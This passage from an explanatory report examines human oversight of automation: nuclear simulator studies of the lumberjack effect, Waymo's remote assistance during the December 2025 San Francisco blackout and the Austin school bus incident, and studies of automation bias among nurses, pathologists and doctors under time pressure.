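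The advice is reasonable, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers in Berlin ran both.

### Licensed crews in a simulator

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who works at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that results from people with a few hours of training may not apply to complex work. Skraaning's institute runs a control-room simulator.

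The other four experiments showed little sign of the lumberjack effect. More automation improved routine performance in one, made it worse in another and made no difference in the remaining two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested a breakdown of the automation, and the degree of automation had no effect there.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, then re-examined four older nuclear simulator studies:

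- In 1998, researchers had sorted six realistic scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the order by counting what the automatic devices and the operators did, and found that almost any order was possible.
- In a French experiment, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or handling failures. The participants were mostly engineers working alone.
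- In a Norwegian experiment from 2002, with licensed operators, awareness rose with automation.
- In 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts looked closely at 17 moments when the operators had probably lost track, but the expected harm to their performance did not appear.

The 1998 result raises a problem that more data wouldn't solve, because a real plant may have no single degree of automation to compare. Many of its automatic devices start and stop as the work changes, whereas a researcher in a laboratory can change the automation and keep the task the same.

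Jamieson and Skraaning reported the main test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Crews followed procedures with a computerised system that had four versions, from manual to highly automated, and during the work a valve failed to close. Situation awareness had been predicted to worsen with more automation, but it improved. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

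### The reply

Angelina Sebok and three of the four researchers who wrote the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They welcomed a study with professionals but raised five objections to its conclusions.

The most important problem with using this as a test of the lumberjack effect is that a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. The effect concerns losing the automation's help, whereas a more automated procedure system might help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

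They also questioned the measure of awareness, for which operators reported how important various readings were at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended this measure in 2018 by noting that it responded to differences between scenarios, but this doesn't show that it captures what an operator needs to know during a failure.

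Each condition had only eight crews, so it is hard to conclude that automation had no effect. Even if more automation raised the chance of mishandling the valve from 1 in 8 to 3 in 8, only two more crews would mishandle it on average, and a difference that small can easily arise by chance.

The other objections are that the study did not measure routine work and that it discounted the operators' own opinions. The operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher levels of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because the performance measures showed no such effect. Wickens and colleagues reasonably objected that the questions about being out of the loop were the ones closest to the issue.

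### From the laboratory to the control room

The meta-analysis supports the modest claim that when novices do fairly simple tasks, more automation tends to help until it fails, and then makes recovery harder. In the simulator experiment, licensed crews with working automation did not get noticeably worse at handling a fault in the plant. These findings are compatible, but neither source provides good data on licensed crews whose automation gives them a wrong instruction, the case control-room designers most need to know about.

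Licensed operators might do better or worse than the students did. They know the plant far better and work in teams, so they may notice a wrong instruction sooner. But they may also have used the system for ten years without seeing it fail, and could trust it more than a student who first used it that morning. Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that the more automated ones improved performance and reduced workload, but also reduced situation awareness.

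Wickens and colleagues consider the question open, which is fairer than Jamieson and Skraaning's view that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers. The laboratory results are a good reason to check for problems, especially where a machine chooses the action, but they can't replace a test of the actual system with its own crew in which the automation sometimes fails.

### Reactors that may not need an operator's action

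In slides from the Halden Project (2024), a long-running programme of nuclear simulator research, Skraaning expects future plants to have several layers of automation and warns that working with it may become a safety concern. This concern is consistent with his doubts about the lumberjack model, because the model describes only one way automation can cause harm.

In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at the NRC asked whether existing methods of function allocation suit nuclear plants. They narrowed 8,729 sources published since 1983 down to 123. About 39% of these used purely descriptive methods, 24% used quantitative ones, and most of the rest combined the two. The sources seldom mentioned Fitts's list by name, but they still commonly used its approach of dividing work according to the strengths of people and machines.

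Most of the literature recommended a moderate level of automation, around levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a person approves an action or has limited time to stop it. It also recommended shifting tasks between person and machine as the workload changes. Researchers' agreement on these recommendations does not show how well they work. The 2014 meta-analysis explicitly questioned the simple rule that medium automation is best.

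The choice of automation level matters less in some new reactor designs, because they may be safe enough without any human action. In large water-cooled reactors already in use, the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor gets hotter, which gives operators time to find the cause. New designs add more passive safety features, which use gravity, pressure differences or the natural circulation of warm and cool water.

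Dickerson and colleagues show how control room work could be divided using the example of a burst tube in a steam generator, which makes steam with heat from the reactor. If a tube bursts, the reactor will probably shut down automatically, and an operator shuts it down if the automatic system fails. Operators then take many steps in quick succession to isolate the damaged generator, including stopping its water supply, closing its steam valves and sending water to the other generators. Software could take over these steps and leave the operator free to make decisions. Meanwhile, natural circulation cools the fuel without anyone controlling it. Dividing the work only between people and computers would leave out this cooling, so the researchers want methods that also include physical processes when assigning jobs.

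Passive safety doesn't eliminate human error. A maintenance worker can leave a valve closed or refit a part incorrectly, and natural circulation may then fail when the reactor needs it. The mistake may happen months before the accident, when nobody is under time pressure. Staff then have plenty of time to find it but may see no sign that anything is wrong. Dickerson and colleagues therefore want function allocation to cover errors in design and maintenance as well as those in the control room.

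They also want more simulator data, including data from people who aren't operators. The NRC has run three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks and a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. This is a sensible way to get samples larger than eight crews. But the simplified simulators focus on tasks that depend on practised skills or fixed rules, which novices and operators can do in much the same way. These simulators are less suited to testing whether a crew can work out an unfamiliar fault, which was Bainbridge's main concern.

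Operators will rarely use some of their skills, and Dickerson and colleagues point to other jobs with the same problem. Airport baggage screeners get training images mixed in with real bags, so that they keep looking for weapons they almost never see. Missile-defence crews train on an exact copy of a system they may never use in a real attack. Reactor designers would first have to decide which skills are worth preserving this way. For a plant that cools itself, one candidate is recognising that the cooling has stopped, and the researchers want control-room displays to show what the passive systems are doing.

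## Robotaxis that ask people for help

A robotaxi can gain time by stopping, much as a reactor that cools itself gives its operators time to think. Someone in an office a thousand miles away can then answer the car's question about the road ahead. Other automated cars rely on the person in the driver's seat, who may have only a few seconds to take over.

The engineering organization SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may watch a film while the car drives, but has to take over on request. At level 4, nobody has to take over because the car can stop safely by itself, but it can drive itself only in certain areas or conditions. Waymo, which runs the leading American robotaxi service, classifies its cars as level 4.

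### Taking over within seconds

Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average of 2.72 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in that time.

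The average differed greatly between experiments, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest, the car counted down for a full minute and the drivers took about a third of it. Comparisons within experiments show more clearly what makes a difference:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| More time allowed | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
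| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Another meta-analysis, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, covers 42 papers and sorts drivers' other activities by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. This distinction is useful because, in Zhang and colleagues' combined model, looking at something else and holding a device each slowed drivers, but listening or thinking hard had no clear effect.

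Drivers given more time to take over can respond more slowly and still have more time left, so the first row of the table doesn't mean that extra time makes them worse at taking over. Zhang and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, in which drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. That left the first group about 2 seconds and the second about 4. Other reviewers considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds probably enough. Too much time can also make drivers less alert, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles.

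An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds can hide drivers who take too long. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 take 2 seconds and the other 10 take 9 seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds, but if only 7 seconds are available, 10 drivers would fail to take over in time. Takeover time also ends with the driver's first action, which may come before the driver has noticed a lorry in the next lane.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator expect something to happen soon, and they took over a second faster if they had done it even once before. A driver on the road might drive for months before the first request, much like Bainbridge's operators, who rarely ran the plant by hand.

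### How a Waymo gets advice

Companies that run driverless vehicles say that nobody has to respond within seconds. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that a truck should remain safe even if nobody answers its request for help. It might pull off the freeway, for example. Waymo's letter to Markey describes how its own requests work:

1. The car's software finds a situation ambiguous and sends a question. It may do so even when it could confidently continue.
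2. The system assigns the question to a free remote agent with the right certification. Tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
3. The agent looks at the situation and replies, on average within seconds of the request. The software remains in control and usually settles the question before the reply arrives.
4. If a reply does arrive, the software can use it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

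The agents don't watch the cars continuously, so they are not on the loop, and they don't drive the cars either. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

The agents' job is unsuited to preventing collisions, and Waymo leaves that to the car. One of its cars was already braking by itself when it hit a student in Santa Monica. Afterwards, an agent in Michigan called 911 and directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

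In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is enough if few cars need help at once.

When an agent suggests a path, the car can reject the advice, so Waymo is right to stress that the car makes the final decision. But in some situations the car waits for an agent's answer, so a busy agent can delay it. The person is then in the loop, close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

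### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but during the outage they sometimes first asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its driverless service, and they had worked during smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

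Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator this account of the day:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 | The first signals were dark, and the cars crossed them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests rose far above the usual number, and replies took longer |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park or recall the cars |

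Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car up for two minutes.

The stops disrupted emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that first responders moved at least two of these. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. City emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor contacted Waymo's executives directly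 and got through almost immediately.

A stationary car can wait a long time without endangering its passengers, so the requests for help weren't urgent in the way a pilot's or a level 3 driver's task can be. But a waiting car can dangerously delay an ambulance behind it. Waymo's managers had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests to call in more agents or shrink the fleet, but they apparently didn't see the surge coming.

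Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. This seems right, although the software's rule of waiting for an answer made the failure much worse. Waymo's managers had some reasons to carry on. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and Waymo wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

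The rule was sensible for a single car at a single dark signal, but the power cut raised the same question for hundreds of cars at once, just as rising voltage reached many Spanish power stations together. Planning for agents to handle a few unrelated problems is little help in predicting how they will cope with one problem that affects the whole fleet.

Tesla (2026), a Waymo competitor, told the regulator that its ride-hailing cars completed every trip that day. Those cars had drivers who used driver-assistance software, so each had someone on board to decide what to do at a dark traffic signal. Waymo saves most of that labour by sharing agents among its cars, so it can run short of them.

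In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, writes that a robotaxi arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help when a human driver would not. He also suspected that companies manage their queues of help requests badly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so it would make sense to answer the one at the front first, but a system that treats every car separately can't do this.

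### Why a small shortage of agents becomes a long wait

Waymo has not published how many requests its agents received that evening, but an invented example shows how quickly a backlog can build up:

**growth of the queue per minute = new requests per minute − agents × answers per agent per minute**

Suppose 70 agents each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. If 233 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 93 a minute. After ten minutes it holds 930 requests, and a new one waits 930 ÷ 140 = 6.6 minutes.

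The wait would also continue after the surge. If demand then fell to 100 requests a minute, the agents would shorten the queue by only 40 requests a minute and need more than 23 minutes to clear it. If demand had been 120 requests a minute from the start, the agents would have kept up, and a manager checking the waiting times might have seen no problem.

Waymo's published counts of agents and cars are worldwide totals from about two months after the power cut. They don't show how many agents were available to San Francisco that evening. Some may have lacked the certification for these requests, and some were presumably helping cars in other cities. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars.

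The invented demand is also too high for San Francisco alone. A queue of 930 would be larger than the 829 cars that entered the affected area, and a car waiting at one signal can't send a request about the next one. A real queue would level off, but only because so many cars would already be stopped.

With the invented figures, doubling the number of agents would raise capacity to 280 requests a minute and prevent the queue. Reducing the requests by 40% would do nearly as well, since it would bring demand down to 140 a minute. Waymo has since found a way to reduce requests by marking a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars the information they were missing. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a Waymo manager told the city's supervisors that cars that come to dark signals in a marked region don't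 need to contact an agent.

This replaces a long series of separate approvals with one advance instruction. Somebody still has to decide that there is a blackout, but only once, and can take several minutes to do so without blocking a street. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that managers notice the next surge sooner.

Both changes would work well in another blackout but would help less in other emergencies. After an earthquake, cars might have to deal with rubble, diverted traffic and people walking in the road, and no single instruction would cover all of that. Smith noted that a power cut could also take down the wireless networks, and then the cars would get no advice. Waymo's cars can look for a safe place to pull over if they lose the connection, but one could be hard to find in a gridlocked city.

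### A wrong answer about a school bus

A quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law requires drivers to wait. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

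This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear why the agent gave the wrong answer.

Asking a person seemed to reduce the uncertainty, but it made the outcome worse. The car had already stopped correctly, and would have obeyed the law if it had stayed there until the bus moved.

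An answer from someone who is usually right can still leave a lot of doubt. If a car stops in 1,000 situations where its cameras indicate a 90% chance that a bus is loading children, the bus will be loading in 900 of them and not in the other 100. An agent who is right 95% of the time will wrongly answer "No" in 45 of the 900 and correctly answer "No" in 95 of the 100. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or 32%, will be given when the bus is loading children.

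If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the rule for acting at the last useful moment means the car should keep waiting unless the chance that the bus is loading falls below about 1%. Even if a second agent independently gave the same answer, that chance would still be about 2.4%, so the car should keep waiting or gather better evidence. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer against what the cameras show, so it is unknown whether the software does a calculation like this.

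Waymo's main safeguard is that the car can reject unsafe advice. This probably works best when an agent suggests a path, because the car can check whether something is in the way. But the lane past a school bus may be clear, and the reason to stay out of it is a legal rule that depends on the fact the agent got wrong. Following a person's answer despite other evidence is the reverse of automation bias, because the machine relies too much on the human.

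The car's own software also had a history of trouble with school buses. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an evaluation of such incidents in October 2025, and in December Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. After the January case, a Waymo car illegally passed another stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

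### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and published the results at the end of March. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) has five main findings:

- All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the vehicles.
- Only Waymo uses remote staff overseas. About half of its agents are in the Philippines.
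- Only Waymo has a substantial share of agents without a US driver's licence. Those in the Philippines need a local one.
- The average one-way delay in the connection ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and no federal standard sets a limit.
- All seven claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, which the Austin case calls into question.

The first finding is the most important because without the number of requests, nobody outside a company can work out whether it has enough agents. Waymo said that the figure was a trade secret, and that it wasn't very informative anyway because the cars settle most questions before an agent replies. That is a fair reason not to treat every request as a software failure, but it doesn't help a city that wants to know what will happen when the cars can't settle a question themselves. Waymo could give regulators the figure in confidence.

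The evidence for Markey's concern about overseas staff is weaker. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. Waymo gives its median delay as 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when the car is stationary and the bus still has its stop arms out. Local knowledge could matter more, since traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States.

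Markey's report cites research on dangerous delays, of around 300 milliseconds, in remote driving. This research is therefore more relevant to Tesla, whose remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla did not give a figure for its delay. The robotaxi company Zoox replied that its vehicles would not act on guidance based on outdated video if the guidance conflicted with what was really there. This would do little to protect against an agent who misunderstands up-to-date video.

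### New rules, mostly in California

Missy Cummings, who devised the ladder from skill to expertise, said the San Francisco outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California adopted rules on 28 April 2026, four months after the outage. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must then direct their cars to leave it within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

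Remote assistants now need training, certification and a valid driver's licence. The motor vehicle department has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since 1 July, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. This requirement is useful given the earlier wait of 53 minutes, but it doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves, which can still wait in a queue for as long as before.

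Companies must also report "immobilizations", defined as stops in a traffic lane that end with somebody retrieving or driving the car. This definition would leave out more than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. But the state's utilities regulator counts stops of two minutes or more if the car can't continue without outside help, so the two sets of figures could differ widely for the same evening.

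A state bill, SB 1246, addresses capacity more directly. The version before the California Legislature in June 2026 would require companies to maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that might take place at once. In December, there were too few people to answer. The requirement would help with a shortage of connections, but it might not oblige a company to hire more people.

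Federal rules are further behind. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and promised a bill to regulate it. By July, the government was working on safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

Zoox has permission to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis without steering wheels over two years (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Emergency crews moved at least two of the stalled Waymos themselves on 20 December. A firefighter can't get in and drive away a robotaxi that has no steering wheel, so if one blocks a fire engine, it will matter even more how quickly someone at the company answers.

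## Nurses and doctors advised by AI under time pressure

The Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a person gave it a wrong answer. In hospitals, the advice usually goes from the machine to the person. Software estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, or how much of a tissue sample is tumour, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do. Hospitals keep people in this role partly to catch the software's mistakes, but a nurse with six other patients may have only a moment to question an estimate.

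### Two ways to be misled

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. Following wrong advice is a commission error, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that the software recommends even though the patient's notes mention an allergy to it.

An omission error is missing something that the machine did not flag. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a hypothetical nurse on a night shift whose dashboard rates a patient as low risk. The nurse moves on to other patients, and minutes later the patient's oxygen level plunges. The patient's heart rate had been rising slowly for hours, but the software had missed it. The two kinds of error overlap here, because the "low risk" rating is both wrong advice and a missing alarm.

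People who agree with a machine's wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement doesn't prove bias. Researchers therefore often count negative consultations, in which someone gives the right answer, then switches to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier medical studies that found rates of 6% to 11%, and a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

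### The Ohio State nurse study

Morey, Rayo and Woods, who work at Ohio State University, tested how AI predictions affect nurses' judgement. They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review 10 past cases from intensive care. For each patient, the participants rated their concern from 1 to 10. A good rating was high for patients who had a real emergency and low for those who did not. The researchers compared four conditions:

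- no AI help;
- a percentage showing how likely the AI thought the patient was to need emergency attention;
- annotations by the AI that highlighted relevant readings among the patient's vital signs;
- both the percentage and the annotations.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

Performance can fall by more than 100% if it is measured as the gap between the average ratings nurses give to two groups of patients. Suppose nurses without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and the others a 4, a gap of 3 points. Increasing that gap by 60% makes it 4.8 points, while reducing it by 110% makes it −0.3, which means the nurses worry slightly more about the patients who are fine.

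The annotations did not protect anyone from a bad prediction. Adding them to the percentage made no significant difference, and showing them alone had a similar but weaker effect than showing the percentage. This is disappointing because many people hope that seeing a machine's reasons will help users spot its mistakes. The annotations may have failed because highlighting some readings draws attention away from the ones the AI overlooked.

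The misleading predictions were often about patients whom nurses working without AI assessed easily. The nurses and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths, but participants could not reliably tell when the AI was right. Morey and colleagues saw no sign that participants were being lazy or consciously leaving the decision to the AI.

The participants were nearly all students rating records of past patients, whereas a nurse on a ward who doubts a "low risk" rating can go and look at the patient, if there is time. The study compared kinds of advice, not time limits, so it can't show how much worse the problem gets when nurses are in a hurry.

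### Testing people and machines together

Morey and colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing. They choose cases of increasing difficulty, including some that the AI handles well, some that it handles moderately well and some on which it fails. People work through the cases with and without the AI. The researchers compare the results for each kind of case separately, because an overall average can hide serious harm.

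A rough calculation with the nurse study's figures shows how an average can hide this harm. Suppose nurses perform 60% better with the AI on 90 patients in 100 and 108% worse on the other 10, for whom its predictions are misleading. On average, they improve by about 43%, and the average would stay positive until about 36 patients in 100 had misleading predictions. A hospital that looked only at the average would be pleased with the software and might never learn that nurses would have done far better without it on 10 patients in 100.

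Difficulty can also change how strongly people follow the AI. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a 2020 study of liver cancer, pathologists classified tissue samples with and without a computer's suggestion:

| Cases | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder | 76% | 95% | 31% |
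| Easier | 92% | 98% | 65% |

A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points on the harder cases and 26 on the easier ones. Part of this drop may be because the samples the AI got wrong were also unusually hard for people. Still, the pathologists seem to have relied on the AI most when their own evidence was least clear, which is also when they were least able to check it.

This kind of testing is slow and expensive, as Morey and colleagues admit, and it can only include failures that somebody thought of or that appear in past records. They therefore want tests to measure whether people can recognise and recover from an unexpected error, and they warn against just fixing each fault that a test reveals.

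### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues measured the effect of time pressure directly. Before some genetic tests, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. For one common test, the minimum is 25%.

The 28 participants, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, first estimated this percentage in 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they did it again while seeing an AI's estimate. For half of the images in each round, they had only 10 seconds. The AI was a real system, very accurate on about half of the images and often substantially wrong on the rest.

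The researchers also calculated how much weight each person gave the AI:

**weight = distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)**

For example, a pathologist might first estimate 20%, see the AI's estimate of 40% and settle on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 points of the original 20-point gap, so the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5.

| | No time limit | 10 seconds |
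| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Average weight given to the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The pathologists relied on the AI more when they had a time limit. This was mostly sensible, because hurrying made their own estimates worse but didn't affect the AI's. With the AI's help, the time limit reduced their accuracy very little.

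The pathologists did not make negative consultations more often under time pressure, but their errors in those cases were larger. The comparison of error size rests on only 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied widely. The time pressure also came from a countdown, whereas pathologists are usually under pressure to finish a pile of samples by the evening.

The AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average but slightly increased the number on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with its help, the pathologist crossed to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the AI, because a person who judges the same image twice will sometimes give a different answer. A second round without AI would have shown how often this happens.

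Experience offered some protection. In the study's model, pathologists with more than 15 years of experience appeared to give the AI about 0.18 less weight than those with under five years, though the less experienced group had only two participants.

### More reliance and worse reliance

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do better if they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The participants were laypeople who prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by following a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

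In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer with a recommended limit of one minute per alien. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for people without a timer, then for people with one. "Poor advice" means any recommendation other than the best medicine.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Poor advice followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
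| None | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | |
| Advice first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

The people who saw the advice first relied on the AI less well when they were in a hurry, following much more poor advice. But the AI also helped them more under time pressure, raising their accuracy by 23 percentage points, compared with 11 without a timer. The gain was larger because people in a hurry did so badly without the AI.

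Whether people should answer before seeing the advice depends on how else they could use the time. The best medicine earns one point and a second-best one earns half. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points, while someone who answers first treats about 22 and scores about 17. In a crowded emergency department where every patient needs attention soon, showing the advice first might be better despite the extra mistakes. If a single wrong treatment can kill, answering first seems worth the extra 14 seconds.

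Some people followed poor advice more than others, and those who followed it early in the session tended to keep doing so. On hard problems under time pressure, this group got 55% right when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered before seeing it. The other group gained little from answering first. Swaroop and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis. A hospital could in principle show the advice to different nurses at different points, but the study did not test this.

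In an earlier experiment with 159 people, a timer went on and off every five minutes, and poor advice was not significantly more persuasive while it was on. After working against the timer, people kept up much the same pace when it was off. A short break from time pressure may therefore do little to restore careful habits.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, also distinguish how much people rely on AI from how well they rely on it. They gave 40 software developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The AI saved an estimated 45% of the steps in the one-hour sessions and 31% in the four-hour sessions. Developers who handed over more of the work generally understood their own code less well. But some relied heavily on the AI and still understood the code well, because they had asked it to teach them about unfamiliar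 parts of the task.

### Recommendations in the trauma room

Doctors who treat badly injured children must decide within minutes, on partial information, whether a patient needs blood or brain surgery. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* whether software should recommend a treatment or only organise the information. Their 35 participants, almost all doctors, came from six American hospital systems and worked through 12 cases based on real patients.

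In each case, a voice took about a minute and a half to read out the ambulance report and examination findings. Participants could answer at any time until 30 seconds after the voice stopped. In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display collected the findings as the voice read them and marked the abnormal ones. In the rest, the same display also gave recommendations at the end, three in four of which were correct.

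Participants' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as without support. Information alone had no significant effect, but its results also did not differ significantly from those with recommendations. Neither kind of support slowed participants down.

The recommendations may account for less of the improvement than the headline result suggests. Many participants chose their final answer before a recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap arises because the 64% figure excludes wrong answers that people later corrected. But there were only 15 such corrections after a correct recommendation, so they probably don't explain the whole gap.

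The doctors were also much harder to mislead than the nurses in Ohio. When a wrong recommendation appeared after a participant had already chosen the right answer, the participant kept that answer in 29 of 31 instances. But participants also kept most of their wrong answers when the recommendation was correct, changing only 15 of 66.

The experiments conflict less once we consider whether people saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier studies with seemingly opposite results. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less able to move away from it when it was wrong. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people answered first, and those with less time were less likely to accept the AI's advice. In both, people in a hurry stayed closer to the first answer, whether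 it was the AI's or their own. The pathologists are a partial exception, since they gave the AI more weight under time pressure even though they had already made their own estimates. But they had made those estimates at least two weeks earlier, and they saw the AI's number from the start of the second round.

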